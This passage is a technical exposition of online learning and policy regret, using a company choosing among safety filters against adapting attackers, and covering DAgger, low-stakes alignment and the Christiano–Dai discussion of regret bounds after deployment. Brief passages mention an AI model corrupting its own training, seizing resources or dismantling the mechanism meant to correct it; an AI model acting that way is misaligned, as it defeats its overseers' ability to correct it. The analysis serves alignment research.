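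A company that kept one filter throughout would do much better against the same attackers, who would go on simulating Exp3. Each time the company used its filter, the simulation would record a loss of p, the filter's simulated probability, and divide it by p. The filter's estimated total loss would therefore rise by 1 each time, its simulated probability would shrink, and the attackers would shift towards filters that the company never uses. With the learning rate of the simplified Exp3, about 0.0083, the filter would lose only about 35 over the whole run.

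### Holding each choice for a block of rounds

A guarantee becomes possible if each choice affects losses for only a limited number of rounds. An environment has a memory of m if the loss in round t depends only on the current policy and the m policies before it. An oblivious environment has a memory of zero.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari convert any bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret by making it decide less often:

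1. Divide the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, with τ greater than m.
2. At the start of each block, let the algorithm draw a policy, and keep that policy in force for the whole block.
3. At the end of the block, give the algorithm the average loss of the block, as if it were the loss of a single round.

If the original algorithm has a static regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the new one has a policy regret of at most

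$$\tau R\!\left(\frac T\tau\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

The first term is the regret the algorithm incurs while learning. The algorithm now plays only T/τ rounds, but each represents τ real rounds, so its regret is multiplied by τ. Longer blocks increase this term because they give the algorithm fewer chances to learn.

The second term arises because the losses in the first m rounds of a block still depend partly on the previous block's policy. After that, the last m choices all belong to the current block, so the losses are the same as if its policy had always been in force. A block's total loss can therefore differ by at most m from what it would have been under that policy alone, and there are T/τ blocks. The third term covers an unfinished block at the end, and it disappears if τ divides T.

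For an algorithm such as Exp3, R(J) is a constant times $\sqrt J$. The first term then grows as $\sqrt{T\tau}$ and the second shrinks as T/τ. The two terms are equal in order when τ is of order $T^{1/3}$, which makes the policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. This table uses the simplified Exp3 with four filters, 10,000 rounds and block lengths that divide T.

| Memory m | Block length | Learning term | Memory term | Policy regret at most | Per decision | Per decision over a million rounds |
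|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1,332 | 625 | 1,957 | 0.196 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 80 | 2,979 | 1,250 | 4,229 | 0.423 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 400 | 6,660 | 2,500 | 9,160 | 0.916 | 0.196 |

The last column uses blocks of 64, 320 and 1,600 rounds. At 10,000 decisions, the guarantee is weak even with a memory of one round, and with a memory of 100 it hardly improves on the trivial limit of 10,000. It becomes useful over a million decisions.

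The operator also has to choose τ without being sure of m. Blocks of 16 rounds would raise the bound for a memory of ten from 4,229 to 7,582, and the theorem gives no guarantee if the memory is 16 or more. If the operator knows m, the algorithm can ignore the first m losses in each block, and it then needs a regret guarantee only for oblivious environments.

The block method doesn't require a model of how senders react, because the average loss over a block already includes the effect of their reaction. Scoring all four filters on the log worked well in an oblivious environment, but it can mislead here because the log contains reactions to only one filter. The company has to keep a filter in force long enough to see how senders react to it.

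The length of the environment's memory depends on the attackers. If they adjust their prompts based on the past hour's answers, the method can work with blocks of several hours. But an attacker who saves a successful prompt and reuses it months later gives the environment a much longer memory, and one who publishes it may create the permanent effect in the impossibility proof.

### When changing policy has a cost

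The simplest reaction to a policy is a penalty for changing it. Suppose the losses are otherwise oblivious, but every round in which the policy differs from the previous one adds a loss of 1. Staff may have to learn new rules, for instance, or users may get contradictory answers. This environment has a memory of one round, because the loss depends only on the current policy and the one before it.

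Ordinary Hedge does badly here because it draws a new policy in every round. With four filters at nearly equal probabilities, it switches in about three rounds out of four, or about 7,500 times in 10,000 rounds. Under full feedback, the learner can switch less often by keeping its current policy after each round with probability $e^{-\eta\times\text{loss}}$ and otherwise drawing one from Hedge's updated probabilities. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) cites an algorithm of this kind, the Shrinking Dartboard.

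The remedy leaves the probabilities unchanged. Let r be the factor by which Hedge's total weight shrinks in a round. The chance of having used policy i and kept it is $p_{i,t}e^{-\eta\ell_{i,t}}$, which equals $r\,p_{i,t+1}$. The chance of drawing afresh is 1 − r, so the total probability of policy i in the next round is

$$r\,p_{i,t+1}+(1-r)\,p_{i,t+1}=p_{i,t+1}.$$

The learner's expected loss is therefore the same as Hedge's. It draws afresh with a probability of at most η per round, so it changes policy at most ηT times on average. Adding this to the bound for Hedge gives

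$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}+\eta T.$$

For four filters and 10,000 rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.011, which gives a bound of 250. This is three times Hedge's bound without switching costs, but it still grows as $\sqrt{T\ln N}$.

Switching costs raise regret more under bandit feedback. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) explains why with two policies whose losses rise and fall together along a random walk. One policy's loss is lower in every round by $T^{-1/3}$, which is about 0.046 for $T = 10{,}000$ rounds. A learner that stays with one policy sees only the random walk, so it can learn about the gap only by switching. Even then, the random step between the two rounds hides most of the gap, and the learner needs on the order of $T^{2/3}$, or 464, switches to detect it.

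Making those changes adds 464 to the learner's loss. Without them, the learner can only guess which policy is better, and it loses half the gap per round on average, or about 232 in total. Both amounts grow as $T^{2/3}$.

This argument has a technical flaw, because a random walk soon leaves the range between 0 and 1. Dekel and colleagues fix this with a different random process. The shared part of the loss in round t is its value in an earlier round plus a small random number. The earlier round is found by writing t in binary and changing the last 1 to 0, so round 180 builds on round 176. Over 10,000 rounds, each value is a sum of at most 14 random numbers, so it rarely drifts far.

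The dependence between rounds matters as much as the range. If the shared part were fresh noise in every round, the learner could test each policy in one long stretch, average out the noise and find the best policy with N − 1 changes. In the new process, the learner still gains little information unless it changes policy often.

Dekel and colleagues prove that under bandit feedback with switching costs, every learner has regret of order $N^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ on some sequence, up to logarithmic factors. The block method achieves the same order, so its regret can't be improved much for long runs. The theorem matters little at the scale of the running example. With four filters and 10,000 rounds, the best filter in the construction is better than the others by only about 0.0006 per round, so using a wrong filter throughout would add about 6 to the regret. Dekel and colleagues also prove that any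 bandit algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$ before switching costs will, on some sequence, change policy nearly in proportion to $T$. An operator who needs to limit changes shouldn't run such an algorithm without blocks.

### What full feedback does not recover

Labels solve the problem of a reactive environment when the only reaction is a switching cost, as the contrast between 250 and the much weaker bandit guarantees suggests. But Feng and Loh prove that with more general reactions, even a memory of one round forces a policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor, although the learner sees every policy's loss.

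The construction delays the consequences of choosing a policy by one round. The loss in round t is a switching cost plus the loss that the previous round's policy would have had in the bandit construction. Every policy's loss in round t therefore includes the same amount, which depends on the policy the learner used in round t − 1, so even full feedback gives information about only that policy. Similarly, if lax filtering today brings more attackers tomorrow, tomorrow's labels will show how all four filters perform under the heavier attack, but not how many attackers would have come after a stricter filter.

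The following table combines these results with the classification in Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir. It gives the smallest achievable policy regret, omitting constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on N.

| What the losses depend on | Full feedback | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The current policy only | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| The current policy, plus a cost for each change | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
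| The current policy and the last m | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| All policies used so far | $T$ | $T$ |

These are worst cases. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir show that if the losses, excluding switching costs, are independent draws from one distribution, a bandit learner can keep its regret within a tiny factor of $\sqrt T$ while changing policy only about $\log\log T$ times.

### Low static regret can mean high policy regret

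*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that a learner with low policy regret can still have high static regret when the environment's memory is at least two rounds. In some such environments, every sequence of choices that does well by one measure does badly by the other.

Take two filters, A and B, and let the loss depend on the last three choices:

- If the company uses the same filter as in the two previous rounds, it loses 0.5.
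- If the two previous rounds used the same filter and the company now changes to the other, the change surprises attackers and it loses only 0.1.
- If the two previous rounds used different filters, attackers exploit the confusion and it loses 1, whatever it uses now.

A company that always uses A loses about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. No sequence of policies does better on average, because a surprise is always followed by a loss of 1, so the company's policy regret is close to zero. But its static regret is 4,000, because B would have been a surprise in every round and is therefore counted as losing only 0.1 each time, or 1,000 in total. If the company instead used A for half the run and B for the other half, its static regret would still be about 2,000.

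Alternating between A and B every round has the opposite result. The two previous rounds always differ, so both filters lose 1 each round and the static regret is zero. The company loses 10,000 in total, so minimising static regret in this case would double the harm and leave a policy regret of 5,000.

(The original example sets the loss for a surprise at 0. A company that changed filters after every second round would then lose 5,000 as well and have no regret of either kind. With a loss of 0.1 it loses 5,500, which removes this exception.)

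Arora and colleagues consider two players who each try to maximise their own gain, and the conflict disappears if both use stable algorithms with low static regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last m moves has only a small effect on the probabilities it chooses. In this setting, each player's policy regret is at most its static regret plus a term that measures how strongly the other player can react. For Hedge and Exp3, that term is of order $m\sqrt T$, so policy regret is sublinear too if m is small compared with $\sqrt T$.

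This description might fit attackers who slowly shift their effort towards whatever has worked best, but it would not fit attackers who all switch to a new prompt the day somebody posts it, because their behaviour changes abruptly. An operator should therefore find out how attackers respond before treating low static regret as evidence of good policy.

### A new policy inherits the old one's state

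A policy's effects often persist in some measurable state. Suppose the filters send doubtful requests to human reviewers, and the strict filter has built up a long queue. If the company switches to the moderate filter, the queue remains, so the moderate filter's first results include delays that the strict filter caused. The queue would not exist if the company had used the moderate filter from the start.

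The standard model is a Markov decision process. In each round the system is in some state, the learner takes an action, and the state and action determine the loss and the probabilities of the next state. A policy is now a rule that picks an action in each state. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009) studied an online version in which the losses can change arbitrarily. *Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards* (2019) uses the same setting, in which the learner knows the transition probabilities but not the future losses.

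With this knowledge, a learner that also sees the losses in every state after each round can compute how each policy would have done in the states that policy would have reached. The inherited state then affects losses only temporarily after each change of policy. *A Multi-Armed Bandit Approach for Online Expert Selection in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) separates regret into a steady part, from using inferior policies, and a transient part, from the time a chosen policy takes to settle.

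The size of the transient part depends on how quickly the effect of the inherited state fades. If the effect shrinks by 10 per cent each round, it adds up to at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. Each change of policy can then add as much as 10 to the total loss. With a lower learning rate to allow for this, the version of Hedge that rarely changes policy has a regret bound of about 750 for four policies and 10,000 rounds, up from 250. If the effect never fades, the sum has no limit and the first choice may again determine the whole outcome.

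Other work relaxes one assumption and keeps the rest. In *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári (2013) let an opponent change both the losses and how actions move the state. Their algorithm's regret still grows as $\sqrt T$ if the effect of the starting state fades at a guaranteed rate. With bandit feedback, regret is of order $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case, because switching costs are a special case of a state that carries over, so the lower bound of Dekel and colleagues applies.

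### Counterfactual tracking

Xu (2026), in *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking*, develops this idea for systems whose state is a number or a vector and changes according to

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is the input that the learner chooses, and $w_t$ is an outside disturbance. In the review queue, $x_t$ could be the number of waiting requests above or below a target, $u_t$ the effect of adding or withdrawing reviewers, and $w_t$ an unexpected rise or fall in arrivals. The learner knows the matrices A and B, which are both 1 for the queue.

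Each of the N policies is a rule for choosing the input. The method, which Xu calls counterfactual tracking, works as follows:

1. For every policy, compute the states and inputs that it would have produced from the start under the disturbances so far. This is its counterfactual trajectory.
2. Give the policies weights by Hedge, based on the costs along their own trajectories.
3. Take the weighted average of the trajectories as the reference for the current round.
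4. Apply the reference's input, plus a correction that moves the real state towards the reference.
5. Observe the new state and the whole cost function, work out the disturbance and update the weights.

The correction is necessary because the learner can change its input at once but not its state. When the weights shift, the reference jumps by some amount $\delta$ and the real state is left behind. Let $e_t$ be the distance between the two and $v_t$ the correction. The disturbance affects the real state and the reference equally, so it cancels, and

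$$e_{t+1}=Ae_t+Bv_t+\delta_{t+1}.$$

Errors thus come only from jumps in the learner's own choice. In the queue, a correction of $-e_t$ removes the whole error in one round. Xu measures each jump by the total deviation in states and inputs until the error is gone, and proves that the regret is at most the regret of choosing among the trajectories plus the sum of these deviations over all jumps. Hedge with a low learning rate keeps the jumps small because it shifts its weights slowly.

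For N policies, the resulting bound is

$$L\sqrt{2T\,D\,D_V\ln N}.$$

L limits how fast the cost can change with the state and input, D is the largest distance between two policies' trajectories in any round, and $D_V$ is that distance including the switching cost. For the queue with four policies, L = 1, D = 1 and $D_V$ is at most 3, and the bound over 10,000 rounds is about 288. When there is no state, Hedge guarantees a bound of 83, so the inherited state raises the bound by a factor of about 3.5, but the bound still grows as $\sqrt{T\ln N}$.

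The policies may be nonlinear and may use the entire history, which is unusual for results of this type. The other assumptions are strict. The system must be linear and known, the costs must be convex, the learner must see the full cost function after each round, and it must know limits on the distances between trajectories and on the costs of moving between them. For unknown dynamics when the learner sees only the costs it incurs, Xu cites an earlier bound of order $N^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, the familiar rate for partial feedback.

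The comparison also leaves out some reactions, because it recomputes the state that each policy would have produced but keeps the recorded disturbances and cost functions. If an attacker chooses disturbances in response to the company's inputs, the guarantee still holds, but the comparator faces the attacks that the learner provoked rather than those it would have provoked itself. The result covers attackers' reactions only to the extent that the known state equation captures them, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem.

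Xu proves that the order of the bound is the best possible, using a very simple system in which the input becomes the next state. The loss in each round is the distance between the input and a random target of +1 or −1. Because the target is unpredictable, no learner can expect a loss below 1 per round. In an example with four policies, each policy plays a constant +1 or −1 in each half of the run, and together they cover all four combinations. The best policy in hindsight matches the majority of targets in each half, and over 10,000 rounds its total loss is on average about 113 lower than any learner's. The upper bound for this example is about 615, so there is still a considerable gap in the constants.

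If the costs are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount, regret is only of order ln N, regardless of the run's length. The cost at the average of several trajectories is then lower than the average of their costs, and this difference offsets the losses from both learning and correction. As with other curved losses, this doesn't help a company that chooses among finished filters.

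### DAgger: learning from the states a policy produces

A policy trained to imitate an expert also shapes its environment. Suppose a model learns from records of human moderators handling difficult conversations. If it makes a mistake that a moderator would not have made, the conversation may reach a situation that the records don't cover. The model has no relevant training for that situation, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

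*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from an earlier result that measures this effect. If a policy differs from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, then over a task of H steps its total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as $H^2\varepsilon$. One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can occur, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can affect. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the excess can reach 10.

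Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record the expert at work and train a policy to imitate it.
2. Run the trained policy and record the situations that it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of them, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train the next policy on all the data collected so far, and go back to step 2.
5. After enough iterations, keep the policy that does best in validation.

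Step 4 is follow-the-leader, which failed badly on the alternating sequence of two filters. It works here if the training loss is strongly convex in the policy, because the leader then changes less and less as data accumulate. Any other algorithm with sublinear static regret can replace it.

Ross and colleagues define the loss of a policy in training round i as its average disagreement with the expert in the situations that the current policy $\pi_i$ produces. Static regret over n rounds therefore compares the learner with a single policy scored in situations that the learner's policies produced, which is the objection to static regret in a reactive environment. Their argument still works because it needs only the learner's own losses to describe a real history, and each $\pi_i$ is scored in situations that it produced itself. If $\varepsilon_n$ is the average loss of the best single policy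 on all the collected situations and $\gamma_n$ is the average regret, the learner's losses average at most $\varepsilon_n+\gamma_n$. At least one policy in the sequence must therefore do that well in its own situations.

The guarantee is useful only if $\varepsilon_n$ is small, so some available policy must be able to imitate the expert in all the places where training has led. The damage from the remaining mistakes depends on how well the expert could recover from them. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Replacing the expert by the learned policy one step at a time then shows that the learned policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

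$$uH\varepsilon_n$$

plus a constant, after a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uH. If u is 3 in the earlier example and the error rate is again 0.1 per cent, the first part is 0.3 instead of 10. If a single mistake can ruin the whole task, u may be as large as H, and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation.

In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a simple controller learned to steer from a person's driving on a track that floats in space. With plain imitation, more data didn't reduce the number of falls, because the driver stayed on the track and the recordings contained no examples of getting back from the edge. A controller trained with an earlier method, which mixes several policies at random, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a controller that never fell.

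DAgger's advantage over plain imitation is smaller when a policy has little influence on its later inputs. In handwriting recognition, where only the previously predicted letter carries over to the next input, DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent.

The method assumes that the expert can label whatever the learned policy encounters and that a given policy always leads to the same distribution of situations. The second assumption holds for a racetrack but may fail for a filter that people try to get past, because what they attempt against the current version can depend on what they learned from earlier ones.

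## When policies are frozen, retrained, replaced or added

In 2018, the computer engineer Wei Dai and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed how far a regret bound could protect an AI system after its release, in the comments on *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), a guide to Christiano's work by the user zhukeepa. Christiano's plan, iterated amplification, splits a hard task into subtasks that a model can already handle and trains the model on those subtasks as they come up. He hoped a regret bound would show that the model does the subtasks well.

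Dai observed that a system that satisfies such a bound might seem immune to any change in its inputs, since the bound assumes nothing about them. Christiano replied that the guarantee covers only average performance over a long series of trials. If a developer trains a system for a while and then releases it, it may perform arbitrarily badly until it has learned from new data, and after a catastrophic failure there is generally no chance to learn.

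Dai then suggested using up the regret before release. If training has already pushed total regret to its limit, hardly any can be left for later, whatever the inputs are. Christiano agreed with the logic but called the plan "extremely infeasible". The developer would have to know the exact limit and, during training, find every mistake the model could make.

Some of the regret that the bound allows will therefore remain unused, and Dai pointed out that the learner can incur all of it in consecutive rounds. In the running example, Hedge's regret over 10,000 requests is at most 83. If it has reached 20 so far, the bound allows 63 rounds in a row in which the learner loses 1 and the best filter loses nothing.

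This affects how much anyone can conclude from repeating a test. Christiano wanted to use the trained model to check whether another model is robust. If each check failed 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, five checks in a row would all fail only once in 100,000 cases. Under a regret bound that still allows 63 failures, 63 checks in a row could fail, and only the 64th would be certain to succeed, even if some policy on the list gets every check right. Christiano accepted this because he needed only good average performance. A failed check does no harm beyond wasting a test, and he expected the extra checks to be a tiny part of all training.

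The figure of 63 is higher than necessary for Hedge. Hedge always gives the leading filter a probability of at least 1/4, so its expected loss in a round can exceed the leader's by at most 0.75, and by less as the lead grows. But the figure doesn't limit how many harmful requests get through. When attackers changed their wording halfway through the earlier example, Hedge let nearly 5,000 harmful requests through, while its regret never rose much above 42 because the filter it was following was losing just as much.

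Only further training stops the leftover regret from accumulating, and Dai still worried that training which depends on human feedback may be very slow compared with the system. The developer must then either hold the system back and fall behind less careful competitors, or continue without enough feedback. Christiano agreed that this could happen. He hoped to reduce the human part to very simple questions or remove it, and thought this more likely than not if iterated amplification works at all.

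### What a frozen learner still guarantees

A company that freezes the learner's probabilities at release gives up the worst-case guarantee. With N filters, at least one has a frozen probability of 1/N or less. If that filter loses nothing after release and every other filter loses 1 on each request, the learner loses at least 1 − 1/N per request. With four filters, that is at least 7,500 over the next 10,000 requests, however small the regret was in training. The safest frozen learner by this measure ignores the training data and gives all four filters equal probabilities.

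Suppose in the earlier example, where attackers change their wording after 5,000 requests, the attacks last for 15,000 requests instead of 5,000. Hedge moves to the strict filter around request 10,000 and loses about 5,042 in total, while the strict filter loses 5,000. A learner frozen after the first 5,000 requests loses about 15,042.

Freezing is much less risky if all requests, before and after release, are independent draws from one distribution. A method called online-to-batch conversion then turns a regret bound into a guarantee for a frozen learner:

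1. Run Hedge on n training requests and save the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ that it used.
2. Release the average of these, $\bar p$, and never change it.
3. The probabilities $p_t$ depend only on requests before round t, so request t is as new to them as any request after release. Their expected loss in round t is therefore the same as it would be after release.
4. Averaging over the n rounds, the expected loss of $\bar p$ per request equals the learner's expected total training loss divided by n.
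5. That total is at most the best filter's total plus the regret bound. If $\mu_i$ is the expected loss of filter i per request, then

$$\mathbb E[\text{loss of }\bar p]\ \le\ \min_i\mu_i+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2n}}.$$

For four filters and 10,000 training requests, the last term is 0.0083, and it stays at that value because the learner has stopped updating. Over a million requests after release, the frozen learner may lose 8,326 more than the best filter, while one that keeps updating for a million requests has a regret bound of 833.

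For a short list with full feedback, the company can get this result without Hedge by keeping the filter with the smallest total loss on the training requests. Hoeffding's lemma gives the same bound of $\sqrt{\ln N/(2n)}$ on that filter's expected excess. The conversion is more useful for models with so many possible settings that nobody can find the best one directly. Averaging the settings of a neural network may produce a poor network, but step 3 also works if the developer saves every version and releases one at random.

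The guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the requests shift, and a complete change of traffic leaves no guarantee. If 5 per cent of the traffic changes to a new kind of request, the learner's expected loss can rise by 0.05 and the best filter's can fall by 0.05. The learner's excess loss over the best filter can then reach about 0.108 per request, or 1,083 over 10,000 requests.

### How fast the learner has to be corrected

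*Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) later described the conditions under which continued training would be enough. It defines a situation as low-stakes if a small number of decisions can never matter much, so that only average behaviour over long periods counts, and if those periods are much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. AI systems must therefore be unable to corrupt their own training quickly or to seize resources from people.

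The formal version uses two numbers. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system produces output y at time t and behaves as an aligned model would from then on. The stakes ρ are the largest difference that one output can make to this utility. The latency k is the delay before training catches up, so that the decision at time t + k can use all data up to time t. The goal is a total utility within order

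$$\rho k\sqrt T$$

of an aligned model's. This is useful only if ρk, the damage that the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

Let $y_t$ be the actual output and $y^*_t$ the aligned one. Producing $y_t$ and being aligned afterwards includes the aligned output at t + 1, so $U_{t+1}(y^*_{t+1})=U_t(y_t)$. All intermediate terms then cancel:

$$U_1(y^*_1)-U_T(y_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(y^*_t)-U_t(y_t)\big].$$

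The left-hand side is the total difference between a history of aligned decisions and the real one, and the right-hand side is a sum over single mistakes, each counted with all its later consequences. As in policy regret, the comparison is with what would have happened if the decisions had been aligned. The bound doesn't contradict the impossibility result for reactive environments. When the first choice fixes all later losses, that choice alone can make a difference of about T, so ρ is about T and the bound exceeds the total possible loss.

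The four filters show what the delay costs. Suppose labels arrive in batches of k requests and Hedge updates once per batch. Each batch then counts as one round with a loss of up to k, and the regret bound becomes

$$k\sqrt{\frac{(T/k)\ln N}{2}}=\sqrt{\frac{kT\ln N}{2}}.$$

With batches of 100, the regret bound is 833 over 10,000 requests, or 0.083 per request. With batches of 1,000, it is 2,633. The bound per request depends only on T/k, the number of review cycles. If the system becomes ten times faster and reviewers still complete 100 cycles, the bound per request stays at 0.083, but the total rises to 8,326. Faster systems do more damage before the same correction arrives, which is the situation Dai described.

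Christiano's argument depends on more than short delays. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, has a regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ if the loss is convex in the model's parameters. The loss isn't convex for neural networks, and Christiano says he can't prove much about them, but he expects a similar bound to hold in practice against the best model that training can find. He argues that when gradient descent misses the optimum, it holds back aligned and unaligned models alike. But the best learnable model may be the wrong comparator. If the alternative to the AI system is a team of human moderators, a model can come close to the best learnable one and still do worse than the moderators. The true utilities also can't be computed, because it takes years to learn whether some decisions were right, so Christiano settles for doing as well as the aligned model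 in expectation.

Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had already disagreed about such training in the 2018 comments. Yudkowsky expected trained models to keep "weird squiggles", inputs that look ordinary but make the model fail, however much computing power went into the training. Christiano answered that developers can retrain on whatever inputs arise, and that the evidence so far was consistent with neural networks achieving a regret bound in practice. He thought the harder case was a model that fails by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. In 2021 he still considered the experiments broadly consistent with the theory, but he didn't describe any, so the bound for neural networks remains a conjecture.

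The outcome can be bad even when every decision is low-stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people can't understand the individual steps, things may still get steadily worse, and retraining on a loss that doesn't measure the harm won't help.

### A new version under an old name

So far the filters have stayed the same, but suppose the company retrains the classifier behind the cautious filter, the third on its list. Hedge's bound still holds, because the proof depends only on the losses $\ell_{3,t}$, not on what produced them. But the comparator is now whichever filter occupied slot 3 in each round, so its total loss adds the old filter's losses to the retrained filter's.

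Suppose the moderate filter loses an average of 0.1 per request and the other three lose 0.3. After 5,000 requests, the moderate filter has lost 500 and the cautious one 1,500. The cautious filter is then retrained and loses only 0.02 per request. This is 0.08 less than the moderate filter loses, so the retrained filter needs 12,500 requests to make up the deficit of 1,000 left by the old version. In the remaining 5,000 requests, Hedge hardly ever uses the retrained filter and loses about 400 more than it would have by always using it.

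A bad update to a trusted filter is worse. Suppose the company retrains the moderate filter instead, and the new version loses 0.5 per request. It inherits a lead of 1,000, and Hedge keeps using it until that lead is nearly gone, which takes almost all of the remaining 5,000 requests. The company loses about 960 more than it would have with any of the other three filters. All four slots end with a total loss of 3,000, and so does Hedge, so its static regret is about zero and an operator who watched only the regret would not notice the problem.

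The operator can avoid both problems by resetting the slot's weight when the filter changes. The new version gets a probability of ε, and the others keep their proportions within the remaining 1 − ε. In the proof for Hedge, this multiplies the weight of every unchanged filter by at least 1 − ε and leaves the total weight as it was (if the slot held more than ε before, the others even gain). Each reset therefore adds at most

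$$\frac1\eta\ln\frac1{1-\varepsilon}$$

to the regret bound against an unchanged filter. Against the new version, counted from the reset, the regret over the remaining m requests is at most $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\eta+\eta m/8$. This table gives both amounts for a learning rate of 0.033 and 5,000 remaining requests.

| Probability given to the new version | Added to the bound against an unchanged filter | Bound against the new version |
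|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 159 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 111 |
| 20% | 6.7 | 69 |
| 50% | 20.8 | 42 |

With a reset to 20 per cent, the bad update adds about 7 to the company's loss instead of 960. Resets add little enough to the bound that they can be repeated. Ten resets to 20 per cent raise the bound against an unchanged filter from 83 to 150, whereas restarting Hedge each time would raise it to about 276. Fixed Share makes a small transfer like this after every round, but an operator who knows when a filter changed can make one larger transfer then.

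A reset throws away the old version's record, which is wasteful if the new version decides nearly every case as before. With labelled logs and an oblivious environment, the company can instead run the new version on past requests and give it the total loss it would have had. The company must leave out any requests used in retraining. A classifier that had memorised the log would appear to have made no errors, so it would start 500 ahead of the moderate filter in the example and could then lose nearly 500 more than that filter before Hedge dropped it.

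### Adding and withdrawing policies

The company could also keep the old version and add the new one as a fifth filter. The theory for lists that change in this way calls absent policies "sleeping", and in each round the learner chooses among the policies that are awake. A new policy counts as asleep until its launch, and a policy that the company withdraws counts as asleep permanently from then on.

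Hedge needs only one change. After each round, the learner updates every policy that is awake with its own loss and every sleeping policy with the learner's expected loss. If the learner had drawn from the whole list, sleepers included, its expected loss would have been the same, so the original proof still applies. In rounds when policy i sleeps, its recorded loss equals the learner's and contributes nothing to the regret. If $\pi_i$ is its share of the starting weight, then

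$$\sum_{t:\ i\text{ awake}}\big(\hat\ell_t-\ell_{i,t}\big)\ \le\ \frac{\ln(1/\pi_i)}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

In the example with the improved cautious filter, five equal starting weights give the new version a probability of about 20 per cent when it arrives. It overtakes the moderate filter after about 520 requests. Over the remaining 5,000 requests, the learner loses about 48 more than the new version does. That difference was 400 when the new version inherited its predecessor's record.

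If the company launches a new filter after every 1,000 requests, it has 13 by the end, and the bound is 113 instead of 83. The company doesn't have to know the final number in advance if it gives the j-th policy on the list a starting share of 1/(j(j + 1)), because these shares never add up to more than 1, however long the list is. With these shares and a learning rate of 0.033, the bound against the thirteenth filter is 198, and against a hundredth it would be 319.

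These bounds are weak for a policy that has only just arrived. A filter that joins for the last 1,000 requests gets the same guarantee of 113, which is 0.11 per request. AdaNormalHedge, a rule by Luo and Schapire, adjusts to each policy's own record and has no learning rate. Zhang, Liu and Zhou (2019), in *Adaptive Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions*, use it because it lets the number of policies vary. For each policy, it keeps the learner's regret R against that policy since it joined and the sum C of the absolute differences between their losses. The policy's weight is

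$$w=\frac12\left[\exp\frac{(R+1)_+^2}{3(C+1)}-\exp\frac{(R-1)_+^2}{3(C+1)}\right],$$

where $(x)_+$ means x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A policy that the learner has beaten by 1 or more has no weight. A newcomer, with R = C = 0, has a weight of 0.198. An established filter with R = 20 and C = 400 has only 0.046, so if these two are the only ones with any weight, the newcomer handles the next request with a probability of 81 per cent. That keeps regret low, but few operators would want an untested safety filter to take most of the traffic on its first day. If reviewers label the requests, the company can score the new filter in the background before it joins.

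A learner can also cope with changing losses by regularly adding new policies. The strongly adaptive algorithm of Daniely and colleagues starts copies of Hedge at regular intervals and has 14 running at round 10,000. Zhang, Liu and Zhou noticed that copies started in the same round behave identically until the shorter-lived one ends, so the learner needs only the longest-running copy from each starting round. That leaves five copies running at round 10,000. This shortcut works if the copied algorithm doesn't need to know in advance how long it will run.

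With gradient descent in place of Hedge, their regret on a stretch from round r to round s is of order

$$\sqrt{L\,\log s\,\log(s-r)},$$

where L is the smallest total loss that any fixed setting has on that stretch. It is small for any period in which some setting does well, even if that setting fails at other times. The result requires smooth convex losses, so it could apply only to the company's classifier. For ordinary lists of policies, they report that Jun and colleagues have lowered the regret on a stretch of τ rounds to order $\sqrt{\tau\log(NT)}$, using a method for sleeping policies called sleeping coin betting.

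### Policies that learn only when chosen

An operator decides when to retrain a filter, but other policies change because of the learner's own choices, for example when each filter adjusts its threshold to the results of the requests it handles. *Learning to Use Learners' Advice* (Singla, Hassani and Krause, 2017) studies this case. In each round the learner picks one policy, and only that policy gets feedback and learns. The comparator is the loss the learner would have had by always using one policy, which would then have learned from every round.

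They assume that each policy is a competent learner by itself, meaning that its average regret after t rounds of feedback is at most of order $t^{\beta-1}$ for some β between 0 and 1. A policy that never changes has β = 0, and one that runs Hedge over its own thresholds has β = 1/2. The learner choosing among the policies doesn't know how they learn and can't control it.

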